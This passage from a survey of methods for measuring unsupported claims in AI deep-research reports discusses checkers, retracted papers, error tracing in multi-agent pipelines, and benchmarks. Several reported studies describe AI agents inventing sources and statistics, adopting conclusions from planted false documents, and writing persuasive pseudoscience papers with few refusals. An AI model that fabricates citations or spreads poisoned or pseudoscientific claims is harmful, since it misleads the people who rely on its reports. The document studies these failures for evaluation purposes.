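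The half credit is a compromise between rejecting a claim and trusting a title, not an estimate of how often such claims are supported. If every claim in a report is sound but 30% cite papers whose text the system cannot quote, citation recall cannot exceed 0.85. A system that never supplies quotations cannot score above 0.5, however accurate its citations are. The rule can also be too generous. The claim that Drug Q cut headache days by six a month might earn half credit for citing a paper called "Drug Q for migraine in adults", even though the paper contradicts it.

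A claim with a quotation attached may still be unsupported. The ScholarQA-CS2 metrics do not check that the cited paper exists or that the quotation appears in it. AstaBench therefore discarded quotations from models with no access to the literature, since those models would probably have made them up. A real quotation can also mislead, for example if the system leaves out a following sentence that limits the finding to a few patients.

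### Changed pages and different versions

A source can also change between the day the system reads it and the day the checker does. Suppose a regulator's web page lists Q as approved only for adults, and a report repeats this. If the regulator later approves Q for adolescents and updates the page, a checker will find that the page contradicts the report. A copy archived on the day the system read the page would show that the report matched its source.

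If a cited page has disappeared, an archive can help establish whether it ever existed. Rao and colleagues separated stale links from invented ones this way. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial reports, describes a claim that the software company Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion. Other sources confirmed the claim, but the cited page was missing and the Wayback Machine had no record of it, so the evaluators concluded that the system had invented the source.

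Scientific papers often exist in several versions, and the analysis or the numbers may change between the preprint and the journal article. If a report cites the journal version and the checker finds only the free preprint, a correct figure can look wrong. *RefVerifier* advises caution with preprints for this reason. DeepSciVerify searches preprint servers for free copies, so it could have the same problem.

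A checker may even read the wrong paper. An audit of RefVerifier's downloads found that 93% matched the cited work, which leaves 7% that did not. DeepSciVerify compares titles when it searches for an abstract. If *W*(*t*) is the set of words in title *t*, without common words such as "the" and "for", the similarity between the cited title and a retrieved title is

|*W*(retrieved) ∩ *W*(cited)| / |*W*(cited)|

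The system accepts a title similarity of 0.30 or more. With "for" and "in" removed, "Drug Q for migraine in adolescents" shares three of its four words with "Drug Q for migraine in adults", so it scores 0.75. A search for one trial could therefore return the other trial's abstract, and correct claims about headache days would fail the check.

### What a study should disclose

*Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a review of research on academic ebook collections, classifies each source by whether its author could read the full text, only the abstract, or only a mention in another work. It makes clear when only the abstract was available, and it does not use results known only from another paper's summary. Evaluators could adopt this simple practice.

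A study that reports an unsupported rate should give at least the following information:

- How many claims the checker compared with a title, an abstract, an excerpt or a full paper, and the unsupported rate for each group.
- How long the excerpts were and who chose them, especially if the system under test supplied its own.
- Whether the checker could read tables and figures.
- Which version of each source the checker read, and on what date.
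- How many sources it could not open, and how the claims that cite them affect the score.

Sadeghi and colleagues give the size of DeepSciVerify's chunks as 5,000 tokens in one place and 3,000 characters in another. A token is a short piece of text, typically about four characters of English, so GPT-4 could read several times as much of each paper with the larger chunks.

Claims whose sources the checker cannot read also need a separate label. *SemanticCite* (2025) presents a checker that works with full papers and uses the label "uncertain" when the evidence or context is inadequate for a verdict. With such a label, a study can report the range of possible rates of unsupported claims. Suppose the checker can read the sources for 60 of a report's 100 claims and finds six of those claims unsupported. The rate among the checked claims is 10%, but the rate for the whole report could be anywhere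 from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the other 40 claims are unsupported.

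## How does the quality of the retrieved sources change the score?

A support score measures how closely a report follows its sources, whether or not those sources are right. Suppose a system writing about drug Q also retrieves trial C, which reports the fabricated result that Q ended all headaches in half of patients. The table sorts four sentences by whether a retrieved source supports them and whether they are true.

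| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Headache days fell from eight to six a month [A]." | "Q ended all headaches in half of patients [C]." |
| **Unsupported** | "The author of trial C invented the data." (remembered from training) | "Q cut headache days by six a month [A]." |

A checker that measures support accepts the false sentence from trial C and flags the warning about it. Suppose four of a report's ten claims come from trial C and the other six are accurate. If the model copies trial C faithfully, the unsupported rate is 0%, but 40% of the claims are false. If the model's training data covered the fraud and it replaces the four claims with correct statements from that data, the unsupported rate rises to 40% even though every claim is true.

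Retrieved sources can lack the answer, be irrelevant to the question, contradict each other or be wrong, and these defects affect the score differently.

### Missing evidence

When the sources don't contain the answer, a model can write that they don't, answer from what it learned in training, or claim more than the sources support. The last two add unsupported claims to the report, even if those claims are true.

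Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 biomedical questions, each with a fixed set of two to four abstracts. For 481 of the questions, the abstracts do not contain the answer. For example, one question is about how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but its abstracts cover only how prolactin affects sodium. The models handled 78% of these questions acceptably on average, and 88% when the researchers told them that the evidence was insufficient and how to respond. Even with that help, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, failed on nearly half, while the other six models passed on about 96% or more.

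Retrieval often misses evidence that an answer needs. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed answers to 200 questions from patients and medical exams. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages was relevant. Together the passages covered only 41% of the facts a good answer needed.

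Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. GPT-4o's factuality score for whole responses fell from 68% to 62%, although its score for individual statements fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The models also left out facts they had included without retrieval. When a necessary fact was missing from the passages, Llama included it 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it had no passages at all. When the fact was in a passage that Llama cited, retrieval raised the share of answers that included it from 52% to 57%. A support score would not count these omissions.

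### Irrelevant sources

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which a model was told to answer general-knowledge questions using only three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, so its responses contained no unsupported claims but were useless. With no passages and no such instruction, it answered 84% of the questions correctly.

In Kim and colleagues' study, more than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were irrelevant, meaning that they contained none of the facts the answer needed. Yet 95% of GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage were factual, compared with 97% of those that cited a relevant one. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 94%. Some of the irrelevant passages may still have supported the sentences that cited them. Where they did not, a checker that compares statements with their cited passages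 would have flagged statements most of which were true.

On-topic passages that do not address the claim can also mislead a checker. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, had models label 1,752 health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. They retrieved abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and stored them so that every model saw the same ones. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 score across the three labels.

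| Evidence given | Language models | Small biomedical classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Retrieved abstracts | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reference evidence | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Both kinds of model did much better with good evidence, but the retrieved abstracts barely helped the language models and made the classifiers worse. For claims whose source paper Deka and Singh knew, the first ten search results included that paper only 22% of the time. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) found a similar effect on question answering in several fields, including medicine and astronomy. Accuracy fell when the researchers added distracting passages to questions the model could otherwise answer from its sources.

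### What limits support and what limits coverage

A system can fail because it finds the wrong papers or because it misuses the papers it finds. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* separates the two by using a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, a fixed retriever and one small four-billion-parameter model. Each of the 63 tasks came from a real paper. The model wrote a cited brief on that paper's research question, and the correct sources were the papers that the original paper cited.

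The experiment varied whether the model received the correct papers or whatever the retriever found, and how much of each paper it saw, from 400 to 1,500 characters. The table shows the share of cited claims supported by their sources, and the trustworthy coverage, which is that share multiplied by the share of correct papers cited.

| Characters per source | Claims supported, correct papers | Claims supported, retrieved papers | Coverage, correct papers | Coverage, retrieved papers |
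|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 800 | 51% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1,200 | 52% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Showing the model more of each source raised the support score with both correct and retrieved papers. At 1,500 characters per source, the two scores were the same, even though nearly a third of the papers cited in the retrieved setting were not on the correct list. A second checker found a small gap (65% against 61%). At 400 characters, the retrieved papers scored higher, so a developer who looked only at support would have preferred the worse sources.

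Coverage with retrieved papers stayed near 0.22 because the retriever missed so many of the correct ones. The share of correct papers cited is the product of two other shares:

share cited = share retrieved × share of those retrieved that the model cites

The retriever found 43% of the correct papers, and the model cited about 92% of those, or about 40% of all the correct papers. More text per source could not change the share the retriever found.

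Retrieval explains only part of the low coverage, although the paper concludes that it is the limiting factor. Even when the model received all the correct papers, it cited just 60% of them and coverage reached only 0.33, which leaves most of the problem unsolved. It is also unclear why support rose. The first few hundred characters of a paper are mostly its title and abstract, so the longer extracts gave the model a different kind of text as well as more text.

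### Conflicting sources

The three-label scheme has no label for a claim that one source supports and another contradicts. If a checker reads only the cited passage, it can accept a claim from either side of a dispute.

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested how six open models respond when sources disagree. They gave the models 920 yes-or-no health questions with a web page that supported the correct answer, a page that contradicted it, both pages or neither.

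| Pages given | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Correct page only | 92% |
| Incorrect page only | 43% |
| Both, correct page first | 83% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71% |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers. One of the pages supported each of those answers, whether right or wrong. When models were given only the incorrect page, their confidence was a poor guide, because keeping only the quarter of answers they were most confident about lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The test used web pages written for the public, and conflicts between scientific papers are usually less direct.

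Zhang and colleagues asked models questions about abstracts of scientific papers. In 780 of the questions, the findings conflict and the abstracts do not explain why. Reviewers chose the answer with the stronger evidence, preferring, for example, a randomised trial to preliminary results. The models matched the reviewers' answer only 4–34% of the time, even after the researchers told them that the evidence conflicted and asked them to commit to one main conclusion. The models seldom misread the abstracts. In 69% of the failures, the model did not choose a main conclusion.

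Whether that is a failure is debatable. One question is about how the hormone ANP affects renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, and others found that ANP inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition. A report stating that the studies disagree would be fully supported, and many scientists would consider it the better answer. The low agreement is therefore good evidence that models avoid taking sides, but only weak evidence of hallucination.

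### False documents in deep research

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often false documents change a report's conclusion. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model wrote a false conclusion and documents supporting it, in the style of a paper, a news article, a blog or a social media post. The researchers added some of these documents to the search results of two open deep research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three models. They counted a report's conclusion as changed only if the report presented the false conclusion as its own.

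No report adopted the false conclusion without the planted documents. With one planted document, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations. Adding more documents had little effect, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered, but its style did. With three documents, 61% of reports adopted the conclusion when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Reports also adopted it more often when the documents were attributed to a prestigious institution (61%) than to an obscure one (46%). The researchers tested Google's Gemini Deep Research by supplying the documents as local files, and it adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

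Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading. Those five included the three models that later ran the deep research frameworks. A model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it and still adopt its conclusion when writing a report. The study did not measure whether the cited sources supported the reports' claims, but a report that accurately cited a planted document would pass a citation check.

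*DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar result when agents can retrieve evidence against the false document. Each of its 100 tasks has one correct answer, which an agent can work out from either of two sets of records, such as delivery logs and safety certificates. The researchers then added one short document that directly stated a wrong answer. Among the four models that did well without it, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. Agents often retrieved some of the true records but still accepted the false document.

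In those cases, the wrong answer passes if the checker reads only the cited summary. A checker that reads everything retrieved may find the contradiction, but only if it can combine several records that do not state the answer outright. However, the tasks resemble business investigations more than literature reviews, and scientific papers usually state their findings directly.

### Retracted papers

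Journals retract papers that contain fraud or serious errors, but copies without a warning often remain in circulation. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles. For each article, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarize the article, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools made for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any article. In their overviews and lists of papers, the tools presented between two and eight of the 15 articles without a warning.

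Tools can differ widely in how often they rely on retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one.

Models cannot reliably recognize retracted articles from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly stated that the article had not been retracted in 82–88% of cases. False alarms were very rare, at 28 for 34,070 valid articles. An offline checker would probably make the same mistake, so a claim from a retracted paper would pass unless the evaluator looked up the paper's status.

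### PseudoBench

Sometimes the user supplies the false evidence. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven AI agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with purported evidence. One task, for instance, concerned a perpetual motion machine. The prompt asked the agent to design and carry out a study in support of the claim and to write it up as a paper. A language model then scored each paper from 0 to 100 for quality (*Q*), alignment with the claim (*A*) and persuasiveness (*P*). The benchmark's main safety score is

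Resistance = 100 − (*Q* + *A* + *P*) / 3

The best agent, OpenClaw, scored 27.4 and the worst, Claude Code, 15.4. Agents openly refused at most 4% of the tasks. In a further 1.5–13.4%, they wrote a paper that rejected or substantially weakened the claim.

The resistance score counts a paper's quality against the agent, so it differs from the share of tasks in which the agent resisted. A well-written paper that refuted the claim would lose up to a third of the points. The instructions also explain much of the result. When the researchers gave Codex, an OpenAI agent, a neutral prompt, the share of papers that rejected or weakened the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. Still, about half of the papers supported pseudoscience without any instruction to do so.

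Checking that references exist would catch few of these papers, since 4% to 18% of citations were suspected fabrications, depending on the agent. Checking claims against the material supplied with the task would also catch few, because most agents used that material heavily.

### Real citations to unsuitable sources

A source can be real and accurately quoted but a poor authority on the question. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, looked for such cases in the answers of ten models with web search. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask each other about subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and analysed 761,495 citations. A language model scored each citation from 1 to 5 on three measures, with 1 or 2 counting as a failure:

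- **Fidelity:** whether the sentence reflects the content of the source. 30.6% of citations failed.
- **Suitability:** whether that type of source is credible for the subject. A personal blog might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. 27.1% failed.
- **Purpose:** whether the aim of the source fits the question, which an advertisement would not if the user wanted a neutral fact. 5.1% failed.

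About 20% of all citations failed only on suitability, so they would have passed a support check. The models also ranked differently on fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 had a fidelity failure rate of 42.3% and a suitability failure rate of 8.0%, while Claude Haiku had rates of 12.3% and 30.1%. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. But the ten models come from only five companies, and models from the same company had similar scores, so the pattern is based on few independent cases.

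Suitability depends on the type of source, not on whether a particular page is correct. Some of the blogs were surely accurate, and some official pages were probably out of date. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. Forums were especially likely to block retrieval, so the true suitability failure rate is probably higher than the measured one.

### Weighting sources by reliability

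One proposed answer is to give reliable sources more weight. If each of a report's *n* claims has a verdict *x* (1 if supported, 0 if not) and its source has a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1, the weighted support score is

(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / *n*

The report that copies four claims from trial C scores 60% instead of 100% if trial C has a weight of 0 and trial A has a weight of 1. Setting these weights requires someone to know that trial C is fraudulent.

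General rules for setting weights are crude. To propose reference answers for their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave each source a starting weight of

*w* = *b* + 0.02 × *p* / 100

Here *b* is 0.65 for original research and 0.62 for reviews, and *p* is the journal's percentile by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. A small study in rats and a large randomised trial in the same journal would start with equal weights. The researchers used the formula only to suggest answers and left the final choice to human reviewers. Seo and colleagues' suitability scores draw on more expertise, since ten specialists in each subject rated the types of source. But this is expensive, and the scores still do not assess individual studies.

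Weighting sources by their appearance can backfire. In Zhu and colleagues' study, planted documents were most persuasive when they looked like papers from prestigious institutions, and a formula that rewarded those features would have given them more weight.

On the conflicting questions, Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to commit to the conclusion with the better evidence lowered the share of answers whose claims the abstracts supported by 3.8 percentage points. This happened because some models invented reasons for their choice. The instruction raised the share of answers that followed the required format and reasoning by 10 points, but agreement with the reviewers rose by only 0.9 points.

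Weighting sources cannot correct for studies that were never published. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. In a well-known psychology project, about 36% of 100 studies replicated. If the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.56, but this is only a rough estimate because the 92% is an assumption. Chauhan also proposes metrics that account for retractions, which are more practical because databases of retracted papers already exist.

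### Reporting support and truth separately

A weighted score of 60% could mean bad sources or bad writing, because it combines the rate of unsupported claims with the rate of false ones. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this ambiguity. The report that copied trial C would have an unsupported rate of 0% and a false-claim rate of 40%, which points to the sources as the problem.

The second figure is harder to obtain. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts agreed fairly well on whether a passage contained a necessary fact (0.76, corrected for chance) but less well on whether a statement was factual (0.51). Checking whether a statement is true also takes longer and costs more, as Huang and colleagues found with DeepFact.

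False documents that mislead the writer can also mislead an automated truth check. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify finished DeerFlow reports claim by claim, using search results that still included the planted documents. Depending on the model, 20–58% of reports still endorsed the false conclusion after the check, compared with 60–76% without it. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the system under test did not choose, preferably evidence that experts have vetted.

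### Scoring only questions with sufficient evidence

Evaluators can exclude questions that the retrieved text cannot answer, so that the score reflects only how well the model uses adequate sources. *Sufficient Context* (2024), which introduced this way of dividing questions, found that models often hallucinated instead of abstaining when the evidence was insufficient. Models also made errors when the evidence was sufficient, so the restricted score still has errors to measure.

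Scoring only the questions with adequate retrieved passages makes the test smaller and easier. In Kim and colleagues' study, dropping every question with no relevant passage would remove 31% of the sample, and requiring the passages to cover every necessary fact would remove more. The test gets easier because the discarded questions are the ones on which models are most likely to fill gaps from memory. The restricted score also hides poor retrieval, since a system that finds nothing useful for half of its questions is scored only on the other half.

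Evaluators also have to decide which evidence is sufficient. The eight models that Zhang and colleagues asked to classify the evidence recognised 77% of the insufficient cases on average, so an automatic filter using such a model would miss nearly a quarter of them. If evaluators publish the unsupported rate and the size of each group of questions, readers can see how a system behaves when its search fails.

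## At which stage do unsupported claims enter a report?

A deep research system passes information through several models to produce a report, and any of them can introduce an error. Suppose a report states that drug Q cut headache days by six a month, when trial A found that they fell from eight to six. The error may have entered when one model summarised the trial, or when another wrote the report from a correct summary. The unsupported rate is the same either way, but a developer would have to fix a different part of the system in each case.

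Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a method for finding which component of a system is responsible for an unsupported claim. A component is a model or tool with its own task. They applied the method to the three systems that led a public ranking of open deep research systems in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, a search tool finds web pages and extracts or summarises their text, a note-taker turns the results into notes, and a coordinator assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a component that drafts chapters for the coordinator to edit.

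### Checking each component against its own input

The method compares a component's output only with the input that the component received. This is much easier than searching hundreds of full documents, and it ties any error to one component. A language model, GPT-5 mini, checks one sentence at a time:

1. It copies out, word for word, every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the sentence is a **hallucination**.
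2. It works out which citations belong to each passage and sets aside the passages that have none. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **reliance on uncited input**.
3. It works out which citations belong to the sentence. If there are none, the error is a **missing citation**.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is **insufficient citations**.

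A sentence is correct if it passes every test. Suppose the coordinator receives three notes on drug Q: "In adults, headache days fell from eight to six a month [A]", "In adolescents, missed school days fell by a third [B]" and "Most patients preferred tablets to injections", which has no citation.

| Sentence in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Q cut headache days by six a month [A]." | Hallucination |
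| "Most patients preferred tablets [A]." | Reliance on uncited input |
| "Headache days fell from eight to six a month." | Missing citation |
| "Headache days fell in adults and missed school days in adolescents [A]." | Insufficient citations |

All four sentences could lower citation recall, although only one of them misstates the notes.

To trace errors in a finished report, Hirsch and colleagues first find the sentences that need a citation but whose citations do not support them. They test each one against the coordinator's input. If the test finds an error, they attribute it to the coordinator and stop. Otherwise, they move to the component that wrote the supporting passage and test that passage in the same way, continuing until they find an error or reach an original document. They use copies of the documents saved during the run, so pages that have since changed or disappeared do not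 affect the result.

Two graduate students labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q (κ = 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final human label exactly for 76% of the sentences (κ = 0.62), though with a sample of 50 the true figure could be from about 63% to 86%. The students and the method also picked the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences, which matters because the tracing follows those passages.

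### Results for three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per component from each task, which gave 110 to 200 items per component. The table shows the share of items with at least one of the four errors. Extracts are copied word for word, so the only error they can have is losing necessary context.

| Output checked | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
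|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Search tool: summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Search tool: summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Note-taker | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter writer | – | 61.6% | – |
| Coordinator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's search tool, which summarises up to three pages at once, did far worse. Combining documents is probably part of the reason, but a commercial search service writes those summaries, so the model differs too. The choice of model clearly matters, since MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarise one page at a time but use different models and have very different error rates.

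The errors in the final reports are distributed differently. The last row of the next table is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of sentences that fail the citation check by the share of traced errors that are hallucinations.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors attributed to the coordinator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
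| Errors that are hallucinations | 31% | 11% | 95% |
| Sentences that are hallucinations (estimate) | 13% | 8% | 88% |

MS-Agent may hallucinate less than AI-Q, even though its citation recall is less than half of AI-Q's. Hirsch and colleagues discard some of MS-Agent's citations because they point to the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A developer who saw only the citation recall could conclude that MS-Agent invents more.

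In AI-Q, about 30% of the coordinator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit's coordinator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, while the other two systems give the coordinator a stronger model than the note-taker. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that the type of error depends more on the model's ability than on the system's design, but they did not test this by changing the models.

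### Errors inherited from earlier components

The method assumes that a component's input is faithful to the original sources, so a component that accurately repeats a false note passes the test. In one AI-Q run, the search tool summarised articles about a new office of the United States Space Force and added commitments to share tracking data that appear in none of the articles. The note-taker repeated one of these commitments and attached links to real articles, and the coordinator summarised the note accurately. Only the search tool failed its local check, but the invented claim still reached the reader, with citations to real articles.

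An inherited error can also become harder to spot. AI-Q's note-taker invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a computer cluster's size, including commands that are not in the official documentation it cited. The coordinator reduced this to a vague statement about "scheduled bounds", which sounds more plausible than the commands.

Local checks can also flag a claim that its source supports. In a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safer food, AI-Q's coordinator included points that were missing from its notes. The check labelled the sentence a hallucination, although the cited page discusses some of those points.

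The tracing procedure tends to attribute too many errors to the coordinator, because it works backwards and stops at the first error. Suppose the search tool changes "to six" to "by six", the note-taker copies the mistake with its citation, and the coordinator copies the claim but drops the citation. The procedure would record the missing citation and stop before reaching the search tool, even though restoring the citation would not correct the claim.

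This may partly explain why AI-Q's note-taker accounts for only 14.8% of the final errors. In a local check of the note-taker's output, 70.8% of sentences had an error and 79% of those errors were hallucinations, so more than half of its sentences contained a hallucination. The coordinator may have left out many of the bad notes, but its own errors may also have masked some of them. In TrajectoryKit, half of the note-taker's sentences had errors, yet the procedure attributed every final error to the coordinator.

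Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much a claim changes as models pass it along. They used claims with insufficient evidence from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. In a chain of five steps, a small model at each step wrote a "verified summary" of the previous model's text without any new evidence. When the same model performed all five steps, 75% of the claims kept their original meaning after the first step and 63% after the fifth. The share of statements with unsupported additions rose from 21% to 31%.

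In a chain of five different models, that share rose from 6% to 59%. Most of the increase came at the fourth model, Mistral, where the share rose from 15% to 47%. Because the order of the models never changed, the experiment cannot show whether Mistral or its position in the chain was responsible.

Cao and Dou then passed each claim along with a record of its source, evidence and support status. In the chains that used a single model, 97% of the claims now kept their meaning to the end, and only 2% of statements contained unsupported additions. The record may have helped because it marked the claim as unsupported, but its format may also have encouraged the models to copy the text. The original claim was still unsupported, and a local check would have caught additions to it but passed an exact copy.

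### Changing one component at a time

Tracing finds where an error first becomes visible to the checker. Changing one component while keeping the others fixed gives better evidence of how much that component matters. In the August 2026 work on ClaimProbe and ClaimWriter, replacing only the report writer cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 (a 62% to 78% reduction).

If both writers receive the same search results and notes, any difference between their reports must come from the writing or from random variation between runs. But the swap does not show that 62–78% of the hallucinations began in the writing, because a better writer might also leave out false notes from an earlier component. A writer can also lower its hallucination rate by making fewer or safer claims. Testing two writers on two sets of notes, one of them checked by hand, would help separate the writer's own errors from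 those already in the notes.

The swap also has to keep the evidence fixed. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) includes two set-ups in which a model searches the web and writes a report. One also instructs the model to keep its conclusions within what the sources establish. Because the model may find different pages each time, any difference between the reports could come from the search or from the writing.

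Hirsch and colleagues made two changes to AI-Q and tested each on 50 tasks. Replacing the notes with the page extracts they were based on raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Keeping the notes but telling the coordinator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The recall gains of about 5 points are uncertain because the standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points.

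The new instruction seems to have improved citations without reducing hallucination. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the coordinator's errors, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40%. Combining these shares with citation recall suggests that the coordinator hallucinated in about 9% of sentences both before and after the change. This figure is rough because the original shares come from the smaller sample of 20 tasks.

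Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, change individual claims instead of a whole component. Their system searches a failed run for claims that several independent sources refute, replaces one or more of them with corrections, and restarts the run from that point with everything earlier unchanged. If the final answer becomes correct, they treat the replaced claims as the root cause.

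They tried this on 141 protein questions that a model had answered incorrectly or not at all, and the reruns produced the correct answer for 65 (46%). Corrections worked for 13 of the 36 runs with a factual error (36%) and 33 of the 68 in which the model had the right evidence but did not connect it to the answer (49%). Some of these successes may be luck, since the model regenerates the later steps and the system can try several corrections. Rerunning the same steps without a correction would show how often the answer changes by chance. The test also needs a known correct answer, which a long report does not have, although evaluators could test whether a correction makes a particular sentence supported.

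### Auditing the whole research trajectory

Commercial systems rarely let outsiders swap components, but many display their searches and interim findings as they work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used these displays to reconstruct the research trajectory, the sequence of plans, searches and summaries that leads to a report. They treat the displays as a proxy for the real process because a provider may not show everything.

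Unlike a local check, their audit compares claims with retrieved documents at every stage, so an interim summary cannot pass just because it agrees with an earlier one. It looks for four kinds of failure:

- **Grounding:** a claim has no support in anything retrieved (fabrication), or only in a document other than the one it cites (misattribution).
- **Noise:** the system finds relevant material but ignores it in favour of less relevant material.
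- **Intent:** a planned step misreads the question or the plan neglects one of its conditions, for example by searching for trials in adults when the user asked about adolescents.
- **Propagation:** a planned step builds on an earlier hallucination. If an interim summary invents a link between Q and kidney damage, a search for ways to treat that damage would count.

To measure noise, the audit groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. The penalty for ignoring a group is

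*P* = *S* × *N* / *R*

Here *S* is the size of the group, *R* is its rank (1 is the most relevant) and *N* is the number of lower-ranked groups that the system used. If the system ignores the second-ranked group, which has six passages, but uses three less relevant groups, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. The noise score is the total penalty divided by the worst possible total. Zhan and colleagues call ignoring relevant groups in this way a form of hallucination, but a report can ignore important evidence without containing an unsupported claim.

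The study tested six systems on 100 questions. Of these, 75 were chosen because two other systems had hallucinated heavily on them, and the other 25 were altered to be unanswerable. The hallucination rates are therefore higher than ordinary use would produce. The claim percentages cover the whole trajectory as well as the report.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Planned steps built on a hallucination |
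|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

The first four systems have almost the same total of fabricated and misattributed claims, between 22% and 23%. But about two-thirds of OpenAI's total is fabrication, compared with less than half of Perplexity's. Checking claims only against the cited passages would not reveal this difference.

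The last column counts only planned steps, so it would not include a false interim finding that the system copied into its report. Its low figures therefore do not mean that errors seldom spread. Zhan and colleagues identify propagation as one of the main mechanisms behind the failures.

The audit's claim checker was 95.2% accurate on FEVER and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a version of SciFact with a larger pool of abstracts. The other measures have no such benchmark, so two annotators labelled about 8,800 items from 20 trajectories and agreed well (κ = 0.83). Zhan and colleagues then used the labels to refine the audit over three rounds, so its good final performance on those trajectories is weak evidence of how well it works on new ones.

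## Can hallucination rates be compared across models?

Someone choosing a model to write literature reviews can compare models' hallucination rates only if researchers measured them all in the same way. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as web searches, 79% of its citations passed a fact check. Only 17% passed when they allowed up to 150 calls, and a ranking could report either figure for the model.

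### Three tests for each citation

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, ran 14 models as research agents with web search. The questions came from a pool of 130, drawn from DeepResearch Bench, a set of specialist research tasks, and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find online. For each sentence and each source that it cites, the researchers asked three questions:

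- Does the link open?
- Is the page on the same topic as the sentence? A language model judged this from at most 5,000 characters of the page.
- Does the page support the facts in the sentence? A language model answered yes or no. Contradictions, missing evidence and uncertainty all counted as no.

The last three columns of the table give percentages. The three open models are Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B.

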